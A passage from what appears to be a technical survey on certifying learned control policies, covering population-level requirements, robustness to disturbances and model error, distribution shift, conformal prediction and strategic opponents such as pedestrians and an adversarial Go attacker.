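In their running example, everything in state A moves to B, everything in B moves to C, and half of C moves back to A at each step. The requirement is that B's share of the population is at least 0.249 infinitely often. If the population starts evenly divided, B's share goes 0.333, 0.333, 0.167, 0.250, 0.292, 0.229, so it falls below 0.249, recovers, and falls below again. While the automaton waits for B's share to recover, the ranking function their program found is 1 + 250A + 750C, where each letter is that state's share. The function falls by 250 − 1,000B in each step, which is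 more than 1 exactly when B is below 0.249. Its value is always between 1 and 751, so no wait can last longer than 751 steps.

The certificate is sound and complete for policies that depend only on the current distribution, but such policies may not be enough for every specification of this class. Suppose a fleet must gather at site A infinitely often and at site B infinitely often, and all robots must go straight back to the depot after each visit. Such a policy makes the same choice whenever the whole fleet is in the depot, so the fleet can never alternate between the sites. A policy that also stores the last site visited can make the fleet alternate.

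Akshay and colleagues solved 20 tasks, in times ranging from less than 1 second to 303 seconds. The slowest task was to find a policy under which at least 90 per cent of a swarm is in one cell of a 5 × 5 grid infinitely often. The same task took 10 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid and 6 seconds on a 3 × 3 grid. When they allowed two inequalities for the invariant instead of one, only 8 of the 12 tasks they tried finished within five minutes.

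### A hundred robots instead of infinitely many

These proofs treat the shares as exact. In a real fleet whose robots move at random, the share in a region fluctuates around its expected value. If each of N robots is on the bridge independently with probability q, the share there has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/N), so halving it takes four times as many robots.

For N = 100 and q = 0.6, the standard deviation of the share is 4.9 percentage points. The expected share is exactly at the limit, but the chance that more than 60 robots are on the bridge is 46 per cent. Lowering q to 0.5 reduces this chance to 1.8 per cent, but if the robots choose afresh at every step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is still about 83 per cent. These violations happen because the robots move at random. If exactly 50 robots start in each place and all of them alternate, the share stays at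 50 per cent.

Fu and Dubey (2026), in *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, design policies that allow for the fluctuation. They require that enough of the fleet reaches the target with a set probability, and that at each time until then the share in the unsafe region stays within its limit with a set probability. The method tracks the expected shares and their covariance. At each step, it carries forward the existing covariance and adds a term, proportional to 1/N, for the robots' latest random moves.

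Cantelli's inequality bounds the risk using these numbers. A quantity with standard deviation σ exceeds its mean by d or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + d²). For 100 robots with q = 0.5, σ is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 above the mean, so the bound is 20 per cent. The true probability is 1.8 per cent. The bound is much larger because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Reducing the bound to 5 per cent would require an expected share of at most about 39 per cent, although an exact calculation would allow about 52 per cent.

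The method improves the policy in small steps, each of which solves a convex optimisation problem. Fu and Dubey compared it with a standard plan that applies the limits only to the expected shares:

- In a grid with a wall and three openings, each opening could hold at most 30 per cent of the robots, and the allowed chance of a violation was 40 per cent. The standard plan's violation rate rose from 38 per cent with 10 robots to 47 per cent with 100. The new method kept it at or below 12 per cent for fleets of 20 or more, and lost less than 5 per cent of the reward.
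- In a fleet of electric vehicles sharing a transformer, at most half could charge fast at once, and the allowed chance of a violation was 30 per cent. The standard plan exceeded the limit at its worst time step in 45 to 52 per cent of runs, whatever the size of the fleet. With 50 or more vehicles, the new method's rate was at most 8 per cent, for about 4 to 8 per cent less reward.

A larger fleet doesn't help the standard plan because the plan's expected share is exactly at the limit. The actual share fluctuates less in a larger fleet, but it still violates the limit about half the time.

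The violation rates are estimates from 500 simulated runs per fleet size, not proofs. The total computing time, including those runs, was less than three minutes. The recursions for the mean and covariance are approximations, and a rigorous certificate also needs proven bounds on their errors, which the reported margins leave out. The method also assumes that the robots' random moves are independent. A storm that delays half the fleet at once does not average out, however many robots there are, and Fu and Dubey leave such common noise to future work.

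### Keeping a distribution stable

Stability can also be defined for a population. *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the definition of asymptotic stability but replaces the distance from an equilibrium with a measure of how much the current distribution differs from a target distribution.

A population can be stable in this sense even if none of its members settles. Suppose many copies of the running example move in steps of 0.1, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to each copy at every step. If the motor had no limit, the next state would be 0.9x plus noise, so the population's mean m would become 0.9m and its variance v would become 0.81v + 0.01. Each copy would keep moving, but m would converge to 0 and v to about 0.053. The function W = m² + (v − 0.053)² would fall by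 at least about 19 per cent per step, so it is a Lyapunov function for the distribution.

With the real motor, some copies pass ±1 and never return. At the earlier noise level of σ = 0.3, the population loses about 0.12 per cent of its copies per unit of time, so its distribution is only nearly stable.

Shen and colleagues generalize this idea. They describe a distribution by a list of parameters, prove that a function W of the parameters decreases, and transfer the result to the distribution. Errors in the learned model or in the estimated parameters weaken the proof. If these errors can raise W by up to Δ in a step, the proof guarantees a decrease only where W would otherwise fall by more than Δ, so it guarantees nothing in the region closer to the target.

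Their main experiment uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. The target was a range of speeds just below a speed limit, with the body nearly level. The policies received the mean and standard deviation of recent speed and pitch readings. The best version, trained with the algorithm SAC and a penalty for speeding, was close to the target in 99 per cent of late steps, or 87 per cent with moderate sensor noise. The corresponding figures were 23 and 21 per cent for SAC with a speeding penalty but without the mean and standard deviation inputs or the target.

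Shen and colleagues did not compute their Lyapunov certificates for these learned policies. They checked the certificates only on a linear system with one state variable, using the true model. The HalfCheetah results are therefore evidence from simulation that the training works, but they do not prove stability.

The robot's readings also come from its own recent past rather than from a population at one moment, and the two can differ. In both fleets, every robot spends half its time on the bridge, so the share calculated from its own past would be 50 per cent even in the fleet that overloads the bridge. When evaluating the policies, however, Shen and colleagues compared many runs at the same step. In some runs of the versions without a speeding penalty, the distribution of speeds kept oscillating.

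### Where such requirements are needed

Distributional requirements matter when many machines share something with limited capacity. A navigation service can overload a side street by sending every driver down it, even if the route is good for each driver alone. After a power cut, every house is cold and all the electric heaters come on together, even if each thermostat works normally. The same problem occurs at charging stations and when robot swarms move through narrow passages.

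Machines that share nothing, such as robot vacuum cleaners in separate homes, don't need population requirements because a guarantee for each machine is enough. If a proof already shows that no robot ever enters a region, the share of robots there is zero and needs no further check. Very small fleets are easier to analyse directly. Three robots on the bridge route have only eight joint states, and the 60 per cent rule means that at most one of them may be on the bridge at a time.

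A limit on the share of robots that may fail can't replace protection for individuals. The requirement "at most 1 per cent of the robots may be stuck" allows the same robots to stay stuck forever. A rule that no robot may hit a person has to hold on every trajectory.

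## Disturbances, model error and changed conditions

A proof of stability or safety applies to a model, and a failure rate from tests applies to the conditions of those tests. Before relying on either, an engineer has to answer three questions:

- Does the guarantee still hold when outside forces of limited size push on the system?
- Does it still hold if the model's equations are slightly wrong?
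- Do the test results still count after the conditions of use change?

### Pushes of limited size

With a disturbance d, the running example becomes dx/dt = x + u + d, where |d| never exceeds D. Because this disturbance is bounded, unlike white noise, a guarantee can hold with certainty. For positive x, the worst case is a steady push of +D. Up to x = 1/2, the loop is dx/dt = −x + D, which is negative when x > D. Beyond 1/2, it is dx/dt = x − 1 + D, which is negative when x < 1 − D.

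| Largest push D | Starts that always recover | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | closer to 0 than 1 | at 0 |
| 0.2 | closer to 0 than 0.8 | within 0.2 of 0 |
| 0.4 | closer to 0 than 0.6 | within 0.4 of 0 |
| 0.6 | none | a steady push drives it out |

Once D exceeds 1/2, a constant push moves the state outwards from anywhere in the original region of attraction. At D = 0.6, this push moves the state from 0 to 1 in about 3.6 units of time. Linearisation does not reveal this effect, because the eigenvalue at 0 is −1 in every row of the table.

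The limit of 1/2 comes from the policy, not the motor. The controller reaches full force only at x = 1/2, where the plant already pushes outwards with 1/2, so only 1/2 is left to resist the disturbance. The steeper controller from the section on random systems (−4x instead of −2x) reaches full force at x = 1/4 and has 3/4 left. Under a steady push of 0.6, it holds the state at 0.2. However, it tolerates less delay and has to read the state more often. With a digital controller, the longest stable sampling interval falls from 1.10 to 0.51 units of time.

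### Input-to-state stability and robust invariance

Input-to-state stability describes how far a disturbance can move a system. Schoellig and colleagues define it by the inequality

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ(largest disturbance so far),

where β fades with time, as in ordinary asymptotic stability, and γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with its size. For the running example, |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + D, provided that the start and D are both at most 1/2. The full property requires such a bound for every start and every bounded disturbance, which this plant's weak motor rules out. With the plant dx/dt = −x + u, the same bound holds everywhere.

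Global asymptotic stability does not imply input-to-state stability. The system dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) converges to 0 from every initial state, but its pull towards 0 is never stronger than 1/2. A constant disturbance of +0.6 added to the right-hand side therefore drives x to infinity.

A Lyapunov function V can prove input-to-state stability if its change at each step is at most −α(‖x‖) + σ(‖w‖), where x is the state, w is the disturbance, and α and σ are increasing functions that equal zero at zero, with α unbounded. V then decreases whenever the state is large enough that α(‖x‖) exceeds σ(‖w‖).

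For a safety limit, an engineer usually needs a robustly invariant set, which no trajectory leaves under any allowed disturbance, even one that an opponent chooses. Li and colleagues give a condition that a network verifier can check. For every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance, the next state must lie in the verifier's box and satisfy

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + v,

where v is the most that a disturbance can add. If v ≤ κρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so the state stays in the set. The verifier treats the disturbance as an extra input, which adds dimensions to the boxes it has to split.

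In the running example with steps of 0.1 and D = 0.2, V = |x| works with ρ = 0.8, κ = 0.025 and v = 0.02. This certifies the whole range in the table.

### Trajectories that converge towards each other

A drone that follows a moving path has no fixed equilibrium to return to. Contraction compares its trajectories with each other instead. A discrete-time loop with next state g(x) is contracting on a forward-invariant set if there are a distance d and a factor ρ < 1 such that

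d(g(x), g(y)) ≤ ρ d(x, y) for all x and y in the set.

Any two trajectories in the set then converge towards each other. Contraction also limits the effect of disturbances. If each disturbance moves the state by at most w in this distance, a disturbed trajectory stays within w/(1 − ρ) of the undisturbed one, as long as both remain in the set.

Whether trajectories can be shown to contract depends on how distance is measured. In the undisturbed running example, trajectories from 0.7 and 0.8 both converge to 0, but the gap between them first grows from 0.1 to about 0.18. Ordinary distance therefore shows contraction only for |x| ≤ 1/2. A better distance multiplies each small gap by a weight that depends on its position. The weight is 1 for |x| ≤ 1/2 and 1/(4(1 − |x|)²) for 1/2 < |x| < 1. In the outer region, small gaps grow at rate 1, but their weight falls at rate 2 as the state moves inwards,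 so the weighted gap shrinks at rate 1, as it does for |x| ≤ 1/2. With several state variables, a matrix M(x), called a contraction metric, supplies the weights.

The standard test for a contraction metric uses the derivative of the closed loop, which does not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the weighted distance between neighbouring states to shrink in one step. Any path between two distant states is made up of such short distances, so its length shrinks too. The method first certifies an invariant set with a Lyapunov function, then trains the metric as a neural network and checks the condition with the verifier α,β-CROWN.

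For a pendulum controlled by a trained network, they certified contraction on 88.6 per cent of the verified region of attraction. Verification took 5.8 hours, against one to five minutes for three systems without a network controller. A constant M gave no useful region for the pendulum. They believe this was the first certified contraction region for a nonlinear system under a network controller that reads the full state.

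In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) handled ten state variables by training the controller and the metric together. Their method bounds every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix over a box of states and checks that no matrix within those bounds violates the contraction condition. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take more than 10³⁰ checks, but a theorem about interval matrices reduces the number to 1,024. They also rearranged the condition to repeat quantities less often, which tightens the bounds. Training for a simulated quadrotor took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

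That proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in the certified region, and it places no limits on the control inputs. In simulation, some trajectories left the region, although the controller brought them back. The tracking guarantee requires a tube of states around the planned path to fit inside the region. Given the bounds on this metric, the simplest sufficient condition is a starting error of at most 14 per cent of the path's distance from the region's edge. The region is 20 metres wide but allows only 0.39 radians of tilt either way, so this condition covers starting errors of at most about 0.056, in units that mix metres and radians. Computing distances in the metric itself might extend the guarantee to larger starting errors.

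### Margins for an inaccurate model

Suppose that the real plant differs from the model by an unknown term e(x) whose size is at most ε. This changes the rate of V by ∇V · e, which is at most ε‖∇V‖. The Lyapunov and barrier conditions become

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ε‖∇V(x)‖ < 0,

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ε‖∇B(x)‖ ≤ −αB(x).

If the model satisfies these stricter conditions, every plant within the error bound satisfies the original ones. In the running example, V = x² meets the stricter condition for |x| between ε and 1 − ε, the same range as for a disturbance of size ε. Schoellig and colleagues likewise combine model error and outside disturbances in a single term.

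An error bound that depends on the state can prove more than a constant one. If the real plant is dx/dt = 1.2x + u, the model is wrong by at most 0.2 on |x| ≤ 1. This constant bound certifies convergence to within 0.2 of the equilibrium from starts up to 0.8. The bound |e(x)| ≤ 0.2|x| also captures that the error vanishes at 0, so it proves convergence to 0 itself from every start below 0.83, the true limit.

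A certificate that meets its condition with equality leaves no margin for model error. The barrier in the earlier wall example does this wherever x₂ is above 0.3, so any error in the wrong direction invalidates the proof. If dx₁/dt may be wrong by up to 0.1, the designer can allow for this by building the barrier for a wall at 2.9 instead of 3. For starting states with x₁ = 0, the largest certified x₂ then falls from 0.815 to 0.788.

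For some properties, the slope of the error matters as well as its size. Let e(x) = 0.001 sin(2000x) in the running example. The model is never wrong by more than 0.001, but the error's slope at 0 is 2, which changes the eigenvalue from −1 to +1 and makes the equilibrium at 0 unstable. The state still settles within 0.001 of the equilibrium, which may be good enough in practice, but local stability and contraction both fail.

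*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) shows how slack in a verified contraction inequality allows for model error, given bounds on both the error and its slope. If the slack is η, the inequality still holds when μδ₀ + 2bδ₁ ≤ η, where δ₀ bounds the error, δ₁ bounds its slope, b is the largest eigenvalue of the metric and μ bounds how quickly the metric changes with the state.

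### When the error bound comes from data

Engineers often have to learn the error bound as well as the model, and that bound depends on its own assumptions. Suppose they measure the error of the running example's model at points 0.1 apart and never find more than 0.02. If the error changes at a rate of at most 1, it can't exceed 0.07 between the points, and the loop recovers from every start below 0.93. With the same measurements but a rate of up to 10, the bound is 0.52 and no start is certified. Preciado makes the same point about contraction, where finite data alone provide neither of the two bounds.

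Other learning methods replace the limit on the slope with a different assumption. The overview by Schoellig and colleagues describes Bayesian linear regression, which gives a probability distribution for the coefficients of chosen formulas but understates the uncertainty if those formulas cannot describe the plant. Gaussian processes give a distribution over whole functions and require an assumption about how smooth the dynamics are.

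If a statistical bound on the model error holds at all states simultaneously with 95 per cent confidence, the stability proof built on it also holds with 95 per cent confidence. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the data were misleading, in which case the proof is invalid for every machine that uses the policy. A bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence at each state separately is much weaker. If the errors at 100 states along a trajectory were independent, the chance that all of them stayed within the bound would be 0.6 per cent.

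### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes the dynamics change only in a known place, such as a wet patch on a warehouse floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, showed how to recover part of a probabilistic reach-avoid guarantee without knowing what the change does. Their method uses the same kind of certificate V as before. Let p be the guaranteed probability of success and m the lowest value of V in the changed area. The new guarantee is

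p′ = the smaller of p and 1 − 1/m, provided that m is at least 1.

The formula treats the changed area as unsafe. Outside that area, V still falls on average, so by Ville's inequality the system reaches a state where V is at least m with probability at most 1/m. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a higher threshold that holds for every possible change, because the new dynamics might trap the system wherever it enters the changed area.

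In the earlier coin example, V = x²/0.09 guaranteed success with probability 8/9. If the dynamics change for all x above 0.6, m is 4 and the guarantee falls to 75 per cent. If they change only above 0.8, the guarantee falls to 86 per cent. If the changed area begins at 0.3, the edge of the starting set, the guarantee falls to zero.

Lutz and colleagues tested the method on the nine-room robot example described earlier. An obstacle in one room reduced the guarantee for a passage between two other rooms from 88 to 70 per cent. The guarantee for the robot's planned route dropped to zero because the route ran through the changed room, but recombining the existing policies gave another route with a guarantee of at least 33 per cent.

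Across seven possible changes, VeRecycle's guarantee for a whole route averaged 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for training new certificates from scratch and 42 per cent for refining the old ones. Full recertification averaged 919 seconds per task, and VeRecycle needed about a thousandth of that computation. VeRecycle did worse when the changed room was next to the destination, with 24 per cent against 40 per cent for refinement, because the certificates had unnecessarily low values in rooms that the task did not involve.

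The method can't help with a worn motor, because wear changes the dynamics everywhere. Either the original proof has to include a margin for the wear, or someone has to certify the loop again.

### What test runs show after conditions change

*When Environments Shift* (2026) notes that the conditions a vehicle faces can change after its designers collect their data. Its examples include traffic density, road visibility and social norms. It defines a distribution shift as any difference between the distribution of trajectories when the data were collected and the distribution afterwards.

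As the section on random systems showed, 3,000 runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.001. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between them. Failure is one such event, so its rate in the new conditions is at most about 0.001 + δ, with the same confidence.

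If δ is 0.01, the bound rises elevenfold to 0.011. Three million clean runs in the old conditions would only reduce it to 0.010001. The true failure rate can be close to the bound. For example, if no test involved ice, but 1 per cent of real journeys do and the vehicle always crashes on ice, the failure rate is at least 0.01.

In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic, because total variation counts every difference between trajectories, including harmless ones. In the running example with white noise of σ = 0.3, adding a steady push of 0.03 makes δ about 0.13 over 10 units of time, so the bound allows a failure rate of 2 per cent to rise to 15 per cent. The push lowers one rim of the valley but raises the other, and Kramers' approximation gives an increase of only about a fifth, to 2.4 per cent.

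### The worst case over a set of distributions

A distributionally robust guarantee requires the failure rate to stay below its limit for every distribution within a chosen radius of the test distribution, without assuming that the new distribution is known. The engineer chooses both the radius and the distance used to measure it. With total variation distance, the worst-case failure rate within radius δ is the test failure rate plus δ, up to a maximum of 1.

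The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one has to move probability to turn one into the other, so it accounts for how far the states move. In the undisturbed running example, no run fails if tests start uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.8. An adversary who may move the starts by 0.01 on average can make 4.6 per cent of runs fail by shifting those closest to the edge to |x| = 1. If the tests start uniformly from |x| ≤ 0.4 instead, the adversary has to move each of these starts much further and can make only 1.7 per cent fail. With a total variation ball of radius 0.01, the worst-case failure rate is 1 per cent in both cases, because total variation ignores distance.

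The Wasserstein ball suits gradual changes, such as slightly larger starting errors, while the total variation ball suits rare new situations, such as ice. In both cases, the radius needs to be justified. Data from the old conditions can help estimate the centre of the ball, but not how far the new conditions will be from it.

### Conformal prediction and the exchangeability it assumes

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot's network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and engineers record its error in each of 99 calibration runs. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the error in the next run will be at most 0.8 metres with probability at least 95 per cent, so the robot keeps that much extra distance.

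The argument requires no model of the pedestrian or the network, only that the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Coverage is 95 per cent on average over all runs, but it can be much lower at a crowded crossing. If the new run comes from a different distribution, the chance of a larger error can rise from 5 per cent to at most 5 per cent plus δ.

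A closed loop can break exchangeability by itself, because the policy determines which states the predictor encounters. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes a case where the typical error in each state stays the same but the mix of states changes. For example, suppose errors are below 0.2 metres on straight roads and close to 1 metre on bends, and 98 per cent of the calibration runs are on straight roads. The margin calibrated on these runs is then at most 0.2 metres. If a new policy takes bends in half its runs, this margin is large enough in only about half of them.

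Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- Calibrate each region separately, which here gives 0.2 metres on straight roads and about 1 metre on bends. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC* takes this approach and adds a margin for shifts within each region.
- Weight the calibration runs by how much more common they are under the new policy. Each run on a bend would count 25 times, and each run on a straight road about half. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such weights are hard to compute with many variables, which has held back practical use.
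- Adjust the margin during operation, after each error. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes adaptive conformal inference, which does this without assuming exchangeability. It controls the share of misses over a long period, so many of them can still fall within one bad hour.

The margin can also cause a shift. When the robot starts to keep 0.8 metres away, it takes different paths, and pedestrians may walk differently around it. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds an allowance for this before each update. If the current policy needs a margin of 0.8 metres and the planned change can increase the errors by at most 0.2 metres, the next policy has to be safe with a margin of 1 metre. Small updates keep the allowance small, but its size also depends on a bound on how strongly the surroundings react, which the calibration runs do not provide.

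### From simulator to machine

For most learned policies, the largest change in conditions is the move from a simulator to the real machine. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference in dynamics between the two and warns that policies trained in simulation may fail to transfer. To apply to the real machine, a proof about the simulator's equations needs a margin for model error, and a simulated failure rate needs an allowance for δ.

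A small hardware test can reveal a large gap but cannot rule one out. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 simulated runs without failing, then fails in 2 of 50 runs on hardware. Its real failure rate is above 0.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so δ is probably at least 0.006. If all 50 hardware runs had succeeded, the failure rate could still be almost 6 per cent. Matching the simulated result on hardware would take 50 hours of testing without a failure, at a minute per run.

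Engineers can make a simulated model more accurate by adjusting it with data from the real machine, but a policy retrained on that model needs new proofs and tests.

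## Other agents who respond to the policy

Drivers, pedestrians and rivals can watch a controller and change what they do, whereas a gust of wind does not depend on how the controller has behaved in the past. Testing a new policy against recorded traffic misses these changes because the recorded drivers were responding to other cars.

A strategic property is a requirement that a policy π must meet whatever policy ω another agent follows, within a stated set Ω:

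for every ω in Ω, the closed loop formed by π, ω and the plant satisfies φ.

Here φ can be any of the earlier requirements, such as avoiding a collision. The designer has to choose Ω, and the choice depends on what the other agent wants.

| Other agent | What it wants | Policies in Ω | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case opponent | The controller to fail | Everything it is physically able to do | A vandal trying to crash a drone |
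| Opponent with its own aims | Its own goal, whatever happens to the controller | Whatever serves that goal | A driver who wants to merge first |
| People who adapt | Their own goals, pursued through habits they learn | The habits they may settle into | Pedestrians who discover that a car always stops |

If nothing in the loop is random, a guarantee against a worst-case opponent is the same as one against bounded disturbances, because the opponent knows π and can work out the whole trajectory and choose its sequence of disturbances in advance.

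In a random system, an opponent can do more harm if it observes the state. A steady push of 0.03 raised the failure rate of the noisy running example (σ = 0.3) by about a fifth. By the same approximation, an opponent that sees x and always pushes outwards with the same force raises the rate by about 70 per cent, because it lowers both rims of the valley.

### An opponent who chooses the push

Take the running example without noise, dx/dt = x + u + d, and let an opponent choose d at every moment, with |d| ≤ D. The opponent wins if |x| ever reaches 1.

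As the previous section showed, a steady push is enough to defeat the two-neuron policy from every start once D exceeds 1/2.

A switching policy does better with the same motor. It applies u = −1 when x is positive and u = +1 when x is negative. For positive x, the rate of change is then at most x − 1 + D, which is negative when x < 1 − D. By symmetry, the state returns to 0 from any starting point with |x| < 1 − D, whatever the opponent does. At D = 0.6, it returns from 0.3 to 0 within about 1.4 units of time.

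No policy can protect starts beyond 1 − D, because even full force cannot overcome the plant and the opponent together.

| Largest push D | Safe starts, two-neuron policy | Safe starts, switching policy | Safe starts, best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | \|x\| < 0.6 | \|x\| < 0.6 | \|x\| < 0.6 |
| 0.6 | none | \|x\| < 0.4 | \|x\| < 0.4 |
| 0.9 | none | \|x\| < 0.1 | \|x\| < 0.1 |
| 1.2 | none | none | none |

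At D = 0.6 and D = 0.9 the fault lies in the policy, and at D = 1.2 it lies in the plant. An engineer who tested only the two-neuron policy could not tell these cases apart, and might buy a stronger motor when a better policy would be enough.

The switching policy's drawback is that it constantly reverses the motor near 0. A digital version at D = 0.6 must read the state at least every 0.22 units of time, or the opponent can push the state from just above 0 past −0.4 between readings. A steep two-neuron network is a compromise. If it pushes back with −10x, up to the limit of 1, it withstands any D below 0.9.

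### The value of a game, and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Let J(π, ω) be the controller's payoff, for example its probability of staying safe. Two numbers then matter:

- The value v of the game is the highest payoff that the controller can guarantee against every opponent policy, v = max over π of min over ω of J(π, ω).
- The exploitability of a policy π is the shortfall from that value when the opponent plays its best response, v − min over ω of J(π, ω).

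(Where no best policy exists, limits replace the maximum and minimum.)

In the running example, let J be 1 if a state that starts at 0 stays safe, and 0 otherwise. At D = 0.6 the value is 1 but the two-neuron policy guarantees only 0, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. At D = 1.2 the value is 0, so every policy has an exploitability of 0. Exploitability measures only how much more another policy could guarantee, so an unsafe policy can have low exploitability.

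Sometimes the best policy has to be random. Suppose a courier robot picks one of two corridors while a blocker, choosing at the same moment, guards one. Whichever corridor the blocker guards, the other is free, but neither corridor is free in both cases. The robot can guarantee a success rate of 50 per cent, the value of the game, by picking each corridor with equal probability. A robot that goes left 60 per cent of the time has an exploitability of 10 percentage points, because the blocker can always guard the left corridor and reduce the robot's success rate to 40 per cent. A robot that always goes left has an exploitability of 50 points.

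Researchers cannot compute the exact best response to a policy in a large game, so they train an agent to approximate it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, ISMCTS-BR, which combines tree search with reinforcement learning. The damage a trained attacker does is a lower bound on the damage a best response could do, since a better attacker may exist.

### When the worst case is too strict

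A worst-case opponent wants the controller to fail, but few people on a street want that. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, express the difference through a utility function, which gives the opponent's gain from each outcome. They study image classifiers, where the opponent alters an image slightly to change the predicted label. Their argument has three steps:

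1. A strategic opponent makes whichever alteration maximises its own utility.
2. An adversary is a strategic opponent who gains 1 from every wrong label. No utility between 0 and 1 can reward errors more than that.
3. Training against an adversary therefore amounts to training against the least favourable of all possible utilities.

This protection reduces accuracy when the opponent is milder. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, training against an adversary lowered a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 93.1 to 79.8 per cent. The adversarially trained classifier scored 45.5 per cent against the adversary, but averaged 69.9 per cent against opponents who gained from only one wrong label for each class. Ehrenberg and colleagues propose training against a chosen set of plausible utilities instead. A smaller set reduces accuracy less, but the classifier may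 fail if the real opponent's utility is outside the set.

In control, acting more cautiously usually takes more time. Consider a car passing a pedestrian who stands one metre from its path and could step out at 2 metres per second. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in half a second. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop in that time only if it was travelling at 2.5 metres per second or less. A worst-case guarantee would therefore limit traffic to 9 kilometres per hour beside every occupied pavement, even with instant reactions.

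If the designer assumes that pedestrians never step in front of a car that cannot stop, the car may go faster, but the proof no longer covers a child chasing a ball or someone who has not seen the car. Ω can also vary by place, so that it includes every possible movement outside a school but only self-protective behaviour along a main road.

### Pedestrians who learn that the car will stop

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyzed crosswalks as a game of chicken, in which each of two players wants the other to give way and both lose badly if neither does. Pedestrians hold back partly because a human driver may be drunk or distracted, as UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* explains. A car programmed to yield removes that risk, so pedestrians can step out whenever they like. Millard-Ball expects this to slow automated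 cars in cities and perhaps hamper their adoption, though it could also make streets better for walking.

Suppose a pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a car would lose 5 seconds by waiting, and would give up a million seconds (about 12 days) to avoid being hit. Stepping out is worthwhile if the chance that the car drives on is below 5 in a million. A car that always yields never drives on, so stepping out in front of it is always worthwhile.

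None of these pedestrians is hostile, but together they can stop the car completely. If they arrive at random and the car needs five clear seconds to get through, its average wait is:

- 1.5 seconds with one pedestrian every 10 seconds;
- 17 seconds with one every 2 seconds;
- over two minutes with one every second.

Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. A proof that the car never hits anyone would still hold if the car stood still, so the specification also has to require progress and state an assumption about how people will behave once they have learned how the car drives.

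*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports a test of a possible remedy on a real vehicle. In its model, Sequential Chicken, the pedestrian and the vehicle each choose "slow" or "fast" at every turn as they approach the crossing point. Solving the game backwards from that point gives an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. Each player becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that they won't, which gives the other a reason to yield.

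Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle, which carried a safety operator and never exceeded 0.2 metres per second. Participants had to take small steps, which slowed them by a similar proportion. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57 per cent of the recorded moments of conflict. The chance that they had yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres to almost one near the crossing point, close to the model's prediction.

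In the best fit, participants treated a "crash" as only as bad as a 3-second delay, although the vehicle's own controller assumed 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding uncomfortable closeness as well as contact, in which case a vehicle might deter them without threatening a real collision. The slow speeds and the operator could also explain the low figure. Three crossings ended in emergency stops, and the participants involved said they were deliberately testing the operator, so they had adapted to the backup safety system as well as to the policy. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yields, so it does not measure how much time the game-playing policy saves.

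A game can also have several equilibria, and a guarantee may hold in only some of them. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyses a crossing game in which the pedestrian fears a penalty for jaywalking. The game always has an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. If the penalty is small, it also has one in which both choose at random. A safety proof that assumes the pedestrian waits does not cover this second equilibrium.

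Crash reports show part of how people respond to cautious cars. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including six while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. One driver appears to have reversed into a Waymo twice on purpose. Waymo estimates that its cars have 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. These figures do not show how often people take advantage of a car that yields, because doing so usually delays the car rather than causing a crash.

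### Attacks on strong Go programs

A Go program can play far better than any human and still be vulnerable to an opponent that can only make legal moves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* recounts experiments in which a trained attacker beat the leading program, KataGo, in more than 97 per cent of games. Amateurs could easily defeat the attacker, but it beat KataGo with a "cyclic" attack, which builds up to capturing a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treats as safe.

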